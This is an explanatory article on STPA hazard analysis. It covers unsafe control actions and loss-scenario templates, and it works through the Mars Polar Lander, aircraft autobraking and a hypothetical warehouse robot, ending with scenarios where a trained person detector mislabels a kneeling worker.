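# Loss scenarios in hazard analysis: linking causes to mitigations in the safety case for an autonomous system

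## Hazards, control loops and unsafe control actions

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, done early enough to change the system. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes it as "investigating an accident before it occurs". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with her students and colleagues. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A person or a computer sends commands to a machine, and harm can follow if a command is wrong for the circumstances or if a correct command does not take proper effect. In the last step of the method, engineers write loss scenarios, which are short causal accounts of how either of these could happen and lead to harm. They then look for a change that would block each scenario.

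The results go into a hazard log and a safety case. A hazard log is the maintained register of a system's hazards, their status and their treatment. In the division of safety duties at NASA that Leveson sets out, for example, the system engineering office keeps the hazard logs during testing and operations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It gives the reasons for accepting the log's record that a team has dealt with a hazard. Assurance work can go wrong if a team starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, rather than from a search for unsafe features, as loss scenarios do. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) cites the report on the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which found that the assurance effort had concentrated on showing that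 the aircraft was safe and had neglected the search for unsafe features in its design.

### Accidents in which no part fails

The older methods of hazard analysis mostly start with component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer considers each component in turn and works out what would follow if it failed. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both rely on the idea that an engineer can study a system's components separately and add up the results. According to Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018), this works only if each component acts the same on its own as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and the engineer can examine interactions two at a time. In their view, older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems full of software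 often do not.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of an accident in which no component failed. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines that its software had to shut down at touchdown, which sensors in the legs were meant to detect. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, the sensors picked up the vibration, and the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface. It hit the ground at 50 mph, according to Thomas's workshop slides, *STPA Introduction* (2024). The vibration was within design limits, the sensors worked as intended, and the software responded as specified, so an analyst who examined the legs, sensors and software separately could have found nothing wrong. The software requirements did not mention the false signals. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed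 to be running at that stage, but its engineers started it early to even out the load on the processor.

Leveson defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set out in its requirements. By that definition, the lander's software did not fail. Software that destroys a spacecraft has failed in the ordinary sense of the word, but that sense does not help an analyst, who would already have to know the right requirement to notice that the software departed from it.

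Leveson calls losses of this kind component interaction accidents, to distinguish them from component failure accidents. A related distinction is between safety and reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product consistently while releasing toxic material the whole time. Similarly, a car's brakes can work reliably and still not prevent a crash if the driver applies them too late.

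Similar accidents have happened in other industries. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind that the switches detecting weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy without that signal, because deploying them in the air is dangerous. The pilots expected reverse thrust and applied high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. At Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014, an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This trapped gas in a reactor whose pressure was already rising, and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, the safety features worked as designed until the vessels failed.

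These cases show that such accidents happen and that a list of broken parts would have been a poor guide to them. Because the cases were chosen to make this point, they do not show what share of accidents takes this form. Broken parts still injure people, and STPA covers those accidents too.

### Where the method came from

Every method of hazard analysis assumes some general explanation of why accidents happen. STPA uses STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson introduced in a 2004 paper. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of that paper, gives one of her objections to the usual view of an accident as a chain of events, which is that investigators choose how far back to follow the chain, often based on convenience. In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only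 one possible cause of inadequate control.

In her 2011 book, which later works date to 2012, Leveson turned this model into a method for analysing systems that have not yet had an accident. She wanted the analysis to cover software flaws, design errors and management decisions as well as hardware, to guide the analyst more than a fault tree does, and to be usable before a design exists. *An STPA Primer* (2013), whose first chapter Leveson wrote, is a tutorial with exercises.

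The book had two main steps, finding the potentially hazardous commands and then finding out how each could occur. The 2018 handbook has four because it includes the groundwork as separate steps: defining the losses and hazards, modelling the control structure, identifying the unsafe control actions, and identifying the loss scenarios. By 2026 Leveson was reporting wide use in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less in the process industries.

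### Losses, hazards and causal factors

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Injury is the obvious one, but Leveson and Thomas also list lost missions, leaked information and damaged reputations. One of their examples is a loss of transport on car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

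A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. This definition separates what designers can control from conditions outside their control. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it names a component and directs the analysis toward one cause. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify either, since an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard statement, because the statement should specify what unsafe means for the system.

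*An STPA Primer* takes its definition of "cause" from John Stuart Mill, who held that the cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together bring it about. Fire, for example, needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. An event can have more than one such set. Conditions 1 and 2 may be enough to cause it, and so may conditions 3, 4 and 5. A causal factor is one condition that contributes to an unsafe command or to a command not taking proper effect. A loss scenario describes how such factors combine.

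The primer includes factors that contribute to an accident without being necessary or sufficient for it. Drunk driving, for example, contributes to crashes, even though many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober drivers crash. An analyst who kept only necessary or sufficient conditions would have to leave out drinking, poor training and schedule pressure.

### The control loop

An STPA analyst models a system as a control structure made up of loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends control actions (commands) to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is what it believes about the process. In a person this is a mental model. In software it consists of the values of stored variables, and "belief" is a convenient word for them.

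Thomas traces the Mars lander accident around this loop. The lander's legs, part of the controlled process, vibrated, and the sensors sent back a touchdown signal as feedback. The process model changed to "on the ground" while the craft was still in the air, and the computer then sent the command that disabled the engines. Each of these steps can be shown on a diagram of the loop, even though no component broke. Loss scenarios fall into four classes, depending on whether the problem arises in the controller, the feedback, the control path or the controlled process.

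Real systems have many control loops, usually drawn in a stack with authority running downward from managers to operators to automation to machinery. Leveson and Thomas warn that a downward arrow shows only that a channel for commands exists. A command may still go missing, or the recipient may disregard it, as a pilot can disregard an instruction from air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it. Being able to provoke a response is also different from having control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react but has no authority over it.

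Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of it. An analyst can quickly check a diagram against these conditions before examining any commands. For example, a controller that sets the speed of a motor but receives no feedback about that speed does not meet the third condition.

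### An invented warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot carries goods along warehouse aisles where people also work. The loss to prevent is L-1, injury to a person. The hazard is H-1: the moving robot is closer to a person than its stopping distance [L-1]. The bracketed label links the hazard to its loss, and every later item in an STPA record has a similar link.

Navigation software drives the robot. A separate safety controller has one command, Stop, which applies the brakes. A sensor monitors a protective field, which in this example extends 2.0 m ahead of the robot, and the safety controller must stop the robot whenever a person is in the field. The relevant part of the safety controller's process model is a single entry, which reads either "field clear" or "person in field".

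The robot travels at 2.0 m/s and brakes at 2.0 m/s². The safety controller reacts in 0.3 s, counted from the moment a person enters the field to the Stop command. The example assumes that people stand still, so a person "enters" the field when the robot's own travel brings the edge of the field up to them. It also assumes that the brakes act as soon as the command arrives. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance *d* is

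*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. For this robot they are 0.6 m and 1.0 m, so it stops after 1.6 m, 0.4 m short of the person.

The same formula gives the longest reaction time the design can tolerate, which is 0.5 s. Braking takes up 1.0 m of the 2.0 m field regardless of reaction time, and the robot crosses the remaining 1.0 m in 0.5 s. With a reaction time of 0.6 s, the robot would need 2.2 m to stop and would still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when it reached the person.

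The result depends on assumptions about the person's movement and the brakes. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.0 m/s would cover 1.3 m in the 1.3 s the robot takes to react and brake. The robot and the person would then need 2.9 m between them, so a 2.0 m field would be too short even with the controller at its normal speed. Slow brakes would use up part of the 0.5 s, as a slow controller would.

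### The four types of unsafe control action

A controller's command is an unsafe control action (UCA) if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong duration leads to a hazard in a stated context. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the four types with Autobrake, a function of an aircraft's brake control unit that applies the wheel brakes automatically on landing. The table lists simplified versions of their examples beside those for the invented robot.

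| Type | Aircraft Autobrake, after Leveson and Thomas | Invented warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Gives no Brake command during the landing roll, although armed | Gives no Stop command when a person is in the field and the robot is moving |
| Given | Gives the Brake command during a normal take-off | None found for H-1 while Stop is a plain on/off command |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Gives the Brake command too many seconds after touchdown | Gives the Stop command more than 0.5 s after a person enters the field |
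| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Releases Stop before the robot has come to rest, with a person in the field |

The second type includes commands with the wrong content and commands that should not be given at all. Autobrake, for example, can brake too weakly, or harder on one side than the other. If engineers later gave the robot's Stop command an adjustable level of braking, too low a level would belong in the empty cell in the table. Leveson and Thomas advise reviewers to check any type marked as not applicable, and a change like this could make that marking outdated.

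The fourth type of unsafe control action applies only to continuous commands. If the aircraft instead had two momentary commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake, ending the braking too soon would still be dangerous, but the analyst would record it as a Stop Brake command given too early.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. Thomas illustrates this on a timeline. The controller either sends a command or does not, and a command it sends has content, a start and sometimes an end, any of which can be wrong. The claim covers only the types, so an analyst can still miss a context, such as a wet floor or a ramp.

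The wording of the UCA types has changed slightly since the 2011 book. There, Leveson's first type included both commands that the controller never gives and commands that the recipient does not follow. In the handbook, analysts consider commands that are not followed when they search for loss scenarios, so a UCA now concerns only what the controller sends or fails to send.

An analyst records an unsafe control action even if something else might prevent the harm. For example, pilots may still stop the aircraft manually if autobrake brakes too late, and a person in the robot's path may step aside. STPA leaves such safeguards out at this stage because it is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas add that nobody would deliberately design a controller to send an unsafe command merely because a backup existed.

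### From a well-formed UCA to a controller constraint

A well-formed unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the linked hazard. The most important UCA for the robot is a command that comes too late.

**UCA-1:** The safety controller gives the Stop command more than 0.5 s after a person enters the protective field [H-1].

The controller is the safety controller, the type is "too late", the command is Stop, the context is that a person has entered the moving robot's field, and the hazard is H-1. The context matters most, because engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were dangerous in every context. The analyst therefore has to find the circumstances in which a useful command does harm.

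A common mistake is to write an outcome where the context belongs. Leveson and Thomas give the example "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision", where BSCU is the brake system control unit. The example omits the conditions that make braking unsafe. The same mistake for the robot would be "the safety controller gives the Stop command late and the robot hits a person". An engineer could not derive a rule from this because it doesn't specify the event from which to measure the delay.

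Another mistake is to write the controller's belief as the context. In "Autobrake provides Brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", the false belief is one possible cause of the command, and causes belong to the next step. The context should be the true state, which is a normal take-off. For the robot, the faulty version would be "the safety controller withholds the Stop command when it registers the field as clear". An analyst who began there would look only for reasons why the controller registered the field wrongly, and would miss the case where it registered the person correctly and then spent too long on another task.

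Once a UCA is worded correctly, the analyst can reverse it to get a controller constraint, a rule that the controller must obey. For example, because braking during a normal take-off causes a hazard, Autobrake must not give the Brake command during a normal take-off. If the UCA is a late command, the constraint sets a deadline. Thomas offers a template for this, which the analyst can fill in with the robot's details: controller X shall provide command Y within F seconds of event G.

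**C-1:** The safety controller must give the Stop command within 0.5 s of a person entering the protective field [UCA-1].

Leveson and Thomas leave the number of seconds in their braking constraint "TBD" (to be determined). For the robot, the number comes from the stopping-distance formula and depends on speed, braking and field length. C-1 does not specify a sensor or processor, so designers can choose how to meet it. The safety controller normally reacts in 0.3 s, which meets the constraint with 0.2 s to spare.

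## Finding the causes behind an unsafe control action

Constraint C-1 sets a deadline for the robot's Stop command. In the last step of STPA, analysts look for reasons the safety controller might miss that deadline, using one of two procedures. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a backward search, in which the analyst starts from a UCA and keeps asking what could have caused it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes a more formal approach, in which the analyst fills in four sentence templates for each UCA before looking for detailed causes.

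### The backward search

The analyst has to look for the causes of both unsafe control actions and correct commands that do not take proper effect. Until this step, the control structure shows only which commands and feedback exist. The analyst now adds the sensors that measure the process and the actuators, such as brake valves, that carry out commands.

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command. The controller can break or lose power. Its control algorithm, the rule by which it chooses commands, can be flawed. Another controller can send it an unsafe instruction. Its process model can be wrong, so that it chooses a command that would be correct in a different situation.

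A control algorithm can be flawed in its specification or in its code, and a sound one can become unsuitable as the equipment ages or changes. The human equivalent is decision-making, which depends on training, procedures and experience. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a flight crew sees a fault warning for the brake control unit but leaves the unit on because the operating procedures do not mention switching it off. A common flaw in software is the assumption that an earlier command worked. Autobrake might withhold the Brake command because it has already sent one, especially if no feedback would show that the aircraft is not braking.

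A process model can be wrong because the controller receives incorrect feedback, misreads or ignores correct feedback, or receives feedback too late. Sometimes the designers never provided the feedback. The model's starting values can also be wrong. For example, TCAS, a system that directs pilots away from nearby aircraft, starts with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in flight, when those values may be wrong.

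### From a missing Brake command to a wet runway

Leveson and Thomas analyze the case in which Autobrake is armed but gives no Brake command during the landing roll. They first ask what aircraft state Autobrake would have to register to withhold the command. One possibility is that it wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped. This could happen because the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working.

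Another possible belief is that the aircraft is still in the air. Autobrake would keep this belief if it received no touchdown signal on landing. At this point Leveson and Thomas mark the scenario as unfinished, because engineers cannot prevent the loss of a signal without knowing what could cause it. They trace the signal to its sources, which are the speed of the wheels and the weight on them, and ask how these could mislead Autobrake when the aircraft really is on the runway. Their answers include:

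- The wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly.
- A filter delays the wheel-speed signal.
- A crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.
- The wheel-speed sensors or the air/ground switches fail.

Only the sensor and switch failures involve a broken part.

In the finished scenario for the wet runway, the aircraft lands with Autobrake armed and its wheels hydroplane. The wheels turn too slowly to register as a landing, so Autobrake receives no touchdown signal. Its process model still shows the aircraft as in the air, so it gives no Brake command and the aircraft slows too little. The analyst found these links by working backwards, but the scenario runs forwards from a physical condition to a hazard. An engineer who knows the brakes can check each link separately.

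When a correct command does not take effect, the analyst examines the control path, the route from the controller to the process, and then the process. A wiring error could keep the Brake command from reaching the actuator, or the actuator could respond too slowly. A failed hydraulic valve could also apply the brakes during take-off when Autobrake has sent no command. Within the process itself, low hydraulic pressure could leave the brakes off, or an earlier command might have switched them into an alternate mode that bypasses Autobrake.

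A command can also take effect long after the situation has changed. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who engaged a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door from closing while he was in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The command took effect several hours later, when the worker released the interlock and the door closed, killing him.

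If the analysis also covers security, Leveson and Thomas also ask at each stage how an adversary could produce the same effect, for example by faking a low wheel speed or blocking the Brake command.

### Why a list of factors is not a scenario

In the braking example, a wet runway can cause problems in two ways. It can keep the wheels from signalling touchdown, so Autobrake never gives the command to brake. It can also let the aircraft slide after Autobrake has given the command and the brakes have gripped the wheels. A list of causes would cover both with one entry, "wet runway". An engineer might add a different kind of touchdown sensor and cross the entry off, although the aircraft could still slide.

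According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is listing individual factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", "wheel speed feedback is delayed" and "loss of power". An analyst who works from a list can easily overlook how the factors interact, or miss conditions that contribute only indirectly. In their view, considering factors one at a time amounts to a failure modes and effects analysis.

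A list of causes can leave out how they are connected. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on aircraft malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had predicted that a battery cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to remove smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. Listing a faulty battery and an unpowered valve separately would not show that the same event both caused the smoke and prevented its removal.

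Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing every possible flaw in a system and checking whether each could lead to an unsafe control action. They call this hopeless for complex systems and advise analysts to start from the hazards.

### Four sentence templates

The backward search gives analysts places to look for causes but no fixed format for writing scenarios. Thomas quotes a complaint about this: "The UCA process works well, but the scenario process feels ad-hoc." He wanted scenarios to have a set structure, as UCAs do, so that beginners would not get stuck and reviewers could find gaps.

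Thomas's approach works from the top down. The analyst writes four broad scenarios for each unsafe control action, one for each scenario class, and adds detail later. The analyst looks for solutions to both the broad and the detailed scenarios.

The analyst can classify a scenario with a few yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the UCA occurred at the controller. If it did, the problem is in the controller (class 1) when the controller's input adequately showed the circumstances, and in the feedback (class 2) when it did not. If the controller acted correctly but the process received the wrong command or did not receive the right one, the problem is in the control path (class 3). If the process received what it should have but still behaved unsafely, the problem is in the controlled process (class 4).

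The exact wording depends on the type of UCA. The table paraphrases Thomas's templates, in which the "context" is that of the UCA.

| Class | Command withheld | Command given | Too early or too late | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | Controller withholds the command; its input correctly indicates the context | Controller gives the command; its input correctly indicates the context | Controller gives the command too early or too late; its input indicates the context on time | Controller ends the command too soon or continues it too long; its input indicates the context on time |
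| 2. Feedback | Context is true; input does not adequately indicate it | Context is true; input does not adequately indicate it | Context is true; input indicates it too early or too late | Context is true; input indicates it for the wrong length of time |
| 3. Control path | Controller gives the command; process does not receive it | Controller does not give the command; process receives it anyway | Controller gives the command on time; process receives it too early or too late | Controller gives the command for the right length of time; process receives it for the wrong length |
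| 4. Controlled process | Process receives the command; it does not respond | Process does not receive the command; it responds as if it had | Process receives the command on time; it responds too early or too late | Process receives the command for the right length of time; it responds for the wrong length |

For classes 3 and 4, the analyst reverses the UCA. For example, if the UCA is a withheld command, the class 3 template begins with the controller giving that command. Thomas's wording for the timing column is hard to follow in these two rows because it has the controller *not* providing a command that is *not* too late. In the table, this is a command that comes on time, which seems to be what he means.

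Thomas presents the approach as a more formal version of the 2018 method, which already covered the same four parts of the loop. His earlier slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), describe the same classes but use "inadequate" in most places where the later version has "unsafe". *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025) says practitioners should keep up with improvements to STPA and gives Thomas's scenario step as its example.

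### From a template to a detailed cause

A completed template describes what goes wrong at one point in the loop, but engineers also need to know why. Thomas requires them to ask at least two questions about each template: what failure could cause this, and what could cause it if nothing failed? The simplest way to answer is to ask people who know the system. Thomas reports that specialists on a real project took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes, including feedback that was out of date when it reached the controller.

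Thomas considers this sufficient for an early concept or a light analysis. For more rigour in class 1, he provides a generic model of a controller with six places to look for a cause:

- **Responsibilities:** the controller has a duty that leads to the unsafe command.
- **Decision-making:** its algorithm includes, for example, a fallback strategy that triggers the command.
- **Process model:** it holds a false belief about the process.
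- **Interpretation of inputs:** it draws the wrong conclusion from a reading, or trusts the wrong one when two conflict.
- **Current state or mode:** it has a function switched off, or has gone into a fault mode.
- **Other inputs:** it receives a conflicting reading or an instruction from another controller.

After finding a controller's false belief, an engineer usually also has to find out how it arose. The likely causes depend on the type of UCA. A controller may withhold a command because it never updated its process model, or because the model still holds its starting value. It may give a command because it updated the model wrongly, or give one late because the update was late.

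Analysts need a rule for separating class 1 from class 2, since false beliefs often come from bad feedback. In a class 1 scenario, the analyst assumes only that one input correctly indicates the context. Another input may contradict or override it, as an emergency signal might. The analyst follows the cause to the edge of the controller, identifies the input that would trigger the UCA, and stops there. Whatever made that input wrong belongs in class 2. Without this rule, the analyst would trace the same sensor problems twice. If the input is an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst records it as a UCA of that controller and analyses it separately.

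For class 2, Thomas lists common problems with feedback. The feedback may be late, inaccurate, incomplete or missing from the design, or there may be more of it than the controller can use.

### Mars Polar Lander in all four classes

Thomas applies the templates to the Mars Polar Lander accident. The unsafe control action is that the thruster controller gives the Disable-Thruster command while the lander is in the air.

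In the class 1 scenario, the controller gives this command although its touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air. Thomas's example is a controller designed to ignore the touchdown input after any fault during the descent and rely on something else. He also uses the scenario to point out that the real software had no rule preventing engine shutdown without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, this omission contributed to the crash, and the project's safety assessment missed it because it relied on methods for finding failures.

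In the class 2 scenario, the lander is in the air but the touchdown feedback does not indicate this. Thomas asks how this could happen if nothing had failed. A working sensor reports touchdown only when vibration exceeds its threshold, which he calls X, so the legs must have vibrated more than X. The controller will therefore shut down the engines if vibration exceeds X while the lander is in the air. A mechanical engineer who doesn't know the software can work out what could make the legs vibrate that much before landing. Two possible causes are the unfolding of the legs and the forces from the parachute opening.

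A failure-based assessment could make this scenario look almost impossible. In Thomas's hypothetical example, the software needs all three touchdown sensors to agree, so the assessment counts only a triple failure, with a likelihood of 10⁻⁹. That figure would leave out vibration in all the legs at once, which could trigger every sensor without any of them failing.

In the class 3 scenario, the controller does not give the Disable-Thruster command, but the lander receives it anyway. Thomas does not work out causes for this scenario, but his examples from other projects suggest that another onboard computer could send the command, or that the control path could hold an earlier command and deliver it at the wrong time.

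In class 4, the thrusters do not receive the command but stop working as if they had. One of Thomas's general causes is that a process runs out of something it needs, which for thrusters could be propellant.

The evidence about the real accident is less certain than the worked example suggests. The Special Review Board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) presented the official investigation in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found compelling evidence of premature engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it, so it could not rule out other causes. News coverage was more confident. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that a software flaw was "almost certainly" responsible. The testimony also describes the touchdown sensors as magnetic, so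 Thomas's vibration threshold is probably a simplification.

The board's other plausible causes included a landing site that the craft could not survive and a heat shield damaged by micrometeoroids. Neither fits any of the four scenarios, because neither involves the engines stopping early. The four classes cover only the ways one UCA, or its equivalent, could occur. To find other ways of losing the lander, an analyst would have to examine other commands and hazards.

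### Placing a cause in the right class

*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) applies the classes to a human controller who withholds a command. The controller is a site reliability engineer, who keeps an online service running. The UCA is that the engineer does not return the service to its previous version when the current version is harming clients.

In class 1, the engineer sees the errors but thinks that clients are unaffected because none has complained. In class 2, the monitoring system sends test requests that do not pass through the faulty part of the service. In class 3, a freeze on changes to the service blocks the engineer's command. In class 4, the service receives the command but rejects it, because someone has made an emergency repair by hand and the service no longer matches its records.

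Thomas and colleagues also put two other causes in class 4: the engineer lacks permission to change the service, or needs another engineer's approval. An analyst could equally say that these block the command on its way to the service, as the freeze does, and put them in class 3. Leveson and Thomas's braking example has a similar overlap. It puts a failed actuator under the control path and low hydraulic pressure under the process, though both prevent the brakes from being applied.

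The class a cause belongs to depends on where the team decides that the control path ends and the process begins. Putting a cause in the wrong class does little harm, since the team has still recorded it. The greater risk is that two analysts draw the boundary differently and each expects the other to cover a part such as the brake valves. A team can avoid this by marking the boundary on the control structure before anyone writes scenarios.

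### Comparing the two procedures

Analysts using either procedure examine the same parts of the control loop and should find many of the same causes. The clearest difference is in how they begin. In the backward search, an analyst has to think of a possible cause, such as a false belief, before writing anything. The templates should help beginners most, because the analyst can write four sentences by copying the details from the UCA and then has specific questions to take to the engineers.

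The templates should also reduce repetition. In a backward search, the same faulty wheel-speed sensor can appear under the belief that the aircraft has stopped, under the belief that it is in the air, and under other UCAs. The rule that ends class 1 at the edge of the controller removes some of this repetition. Thomas reports shorter, less repetitive documents but gives no figures.

The formal approach takes longer to teach because it has more rules. Thomas says it is unclear whether it also takes longer to carry out, and that in some cases it has taken less time. His observations are about his own method and come mostly from projects that he, his colleagues or his students worked on.

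For a reviewer, the main advantage of the templates is that they make some gaps visible. A UCA with only three of the four sentences is clearly incomplete, and the reviewer can check whether the team asked about both failure and non-failure causes for each sentence. By contrast, Leveson and Thomas end their own list of reasons for a missing touchdown signal with "Etc.", and nothing in a backward search shows that a scenario is missing.

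This check does not cover the detailed causes. Thomas's lists of these causes also end with "Etc.", and he labels many of his examples "not a checklist". He suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. This is plausible for the four broad scenarios, because yes-or-no questions separate the classes. Such a proof would not show that analysts had considered a detailed cause such as vibrating legs. Finding that cause still depends on asking someone who knows how the legs behave.

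A team can combine the two procedures by using the templates to set out the four scenarios and then searching backwards within each. A small team at an early stage could reasonably do without the generic controller model, but writing the four sentences takes little effort and makes the record much easier to check.

### The robot's four scenarios

UCA-1 is a late Stop command, so the analyst uses the templates for timing. The sensor is a scanner that sweeps the field 10 times a second. The control path runs from the safety controller over a network to the brakes, and the controlled process is the robot moving across the floor. Each of the scenarios below has a cause that involves no failure.

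**LS-1 (controller):** A person enters the field in dusty air, and the scanner reports this on time. The safety controller's dust filter waits for four more scans before accepting the report, so the controller gives the Stop command after 0.7 s [UCA-1]. The robot needs 2.4 m to stop and reaches the person [H-1].

The filter prevents a puff of dust from stopping the robot, and it works as intended. Four scans at 10 Hz add 0.4 s to the usual 0.3 s delay before braking. At 2.0 m/s the robot travels 1.4 m in that time and then needs another 1.0 m to brake. It would still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reached the person. In Thomas's generic controller model, the problem lies in the interpretation of inputs, because the process model changes to "person in field" too late. The original design had 0.2 s to spare, enough for two extra scans.

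**LS-2 (feedback):** A load overhanging the front of the robot hides a person from the scanner as the person enters the field. The scanner reports the field as clear until the robot is less than 1.6 m from the person. The controller then reacts in its usual 0.3 s, but it gives the Stop command more than 0.5 s after the person entered the field [UCA-1], and the robot reaches the person [H-1].

A load can hide someone at a distance but not close up. As the robot approaches a person standing slightly to one side of its path, the angle between the path and the person widens, and the person comes out from behind the load. The limit is 1.6 m because the robot needs that distance to stop with its usual reaction time. If the load hid the person the whole way, the controller would give no Stop command, and the scenario would belong to the UCA for a withheld command.

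**LS-3 (control path):** The safety controller sends the Stop command 0.3 s after a person enters the field. The command waits more than 0.2 s behind other traffic on a shared network, so the brakes receive it too late and the robot reaches the person [H-1].

**LS-4 (controlled process):** The brakes receive the Stop command 0.3 s after a person enters the field, but the robot slows at only 1.2 m/s² because the floor is wet. It needs 2.27 m to stop, so it reaches the person [H-1].

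The stopping distance on the wet floor comes from the same formula as before:

*d* = 2.0 × 0.3 + 2.0² / (2 × 1.2) = 0.60 + 1.67 = 2.27 m

The robot would reach the person at 0.8 m/s. To stop in time on this floor, it would need the Stop command within 0.17 s, but the controller cannot react that quickly even in clean air.

LS-3 and LS-4 link directly to H-1 because UCA-1 occurs in neither. The analyst still files them under UCA-1 because they come from the UCA-1 templates. In both, the safety controller satisfies C-1, but the robot still hits the person. A test showing that the controller always gives the Stop command within 0.5 s would therefore not reveal the network delay or the wet floor.

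The analyst must also consider failures in each class. The processor could crash and restart slowly, the scanner could develop a fault and miss some sweeps, a damaged cable could force the network to resend messages, or the brake pads could wear out. Some of these failures would produce nearly the same timing as the scenarios above, but their different causes may need different solutions.

Small delays in different parts of the loop can also add up. Suppose the dust filter waits for only one extra scan, so that the controller reacts in 0.4 s, and the network holds the message for 0.15 s. The robot could stop in time with either delay alone. With both, the brakes receive the command after 0.55 s and the robot needs 2.1 m to stop, which is 0.1 m more than it has. An analyst who examined the filter and the network separately could therefore approve both. This scenario belongs in class 3 because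 the controller meets its deadline but the brakes receive the command late.

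## Scenarios for learned perception, operating limits and human takeover

The robot's scanner detects objects in the protective field but cannot distinguish a person from a fallen carton. Suppose the robot stops for cartons so often that engineers add a camera and a trained detector. They collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its labels mostly match the ones people gave, so nobody writes rules for recognising a person. Ten times a second, the detector labels each object in the field "person" or "goods", and the safety controller stops the robot only for objects labelled "person".

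A wrong label leads to harm in the same way as any other bad feedback, by giving the controller a false process model, but an analyst can learn less about its cause. When the dust filter delayed the Stop command, an engineer could work out the delay from the filter's rule, but reading the detector's code will not explain why it labels a kneeling worker as goods.

### Why "detect people" is not a full specification

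Nobody can completely define how a person looks to a camera, because people kneel, carry boxes and stand half hidden by shelves. The system learns from training images instead, and these may include few examples of some of these cases.

Teams often specify a success rate instead, such as finding 99.9% of the people in a set of test images. If one person in 2,000 in those images is kneeling, a detector could miss every kneeling person and still meet the requirement, because those misses would lower its success rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The detector could then endanger a worker each time they knelt at a bottom shelf.

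A detector can also give the right label most of the time and still be too slow. Suppose it reports a person to the safety controller only after two "person" labels in a row. The usual reaction time of 0.3 s already allows for the wait for the second label.

**LS-5 (feedback):** A worker enters the field while kneeling at a bottom shelf, a posture rare in the training images. The detector labels the worker person, goods, goods, person, person, so it reports a person 0.3 s later than usual. Until then, the safety controller's process model remains "field clear". The controller gives the Stop command after 0.6 s [UCA-1], and the robot reaches the worker [H-1].

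Three of the five labels were correct. A test that counted a person as detected if any label was correct would record this as a success, even though the robot would hit the worker at about 0.9 m/s.

### Writing a cause that someone can act on

A usable scenario names the condition, the network's wrong output, the controller's resulting belief and the command, rather than saying only that "the network makes an error". In LS-5, a worker is kneeling, the network labels the worker "goods" twice, the controller's belief is "field clear", and it issues Stop late. With this detail, a tester can recreate the condition, and the engineer responsible for the controller can ask whether two wrong labels should be enough to delay a stop.

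The team should also count the kneeling workers in the training images to check the claim that they are rare. If they are common, rarity does not explain the unstable labels, but the scenario is still valid as long as tests reproduce them.

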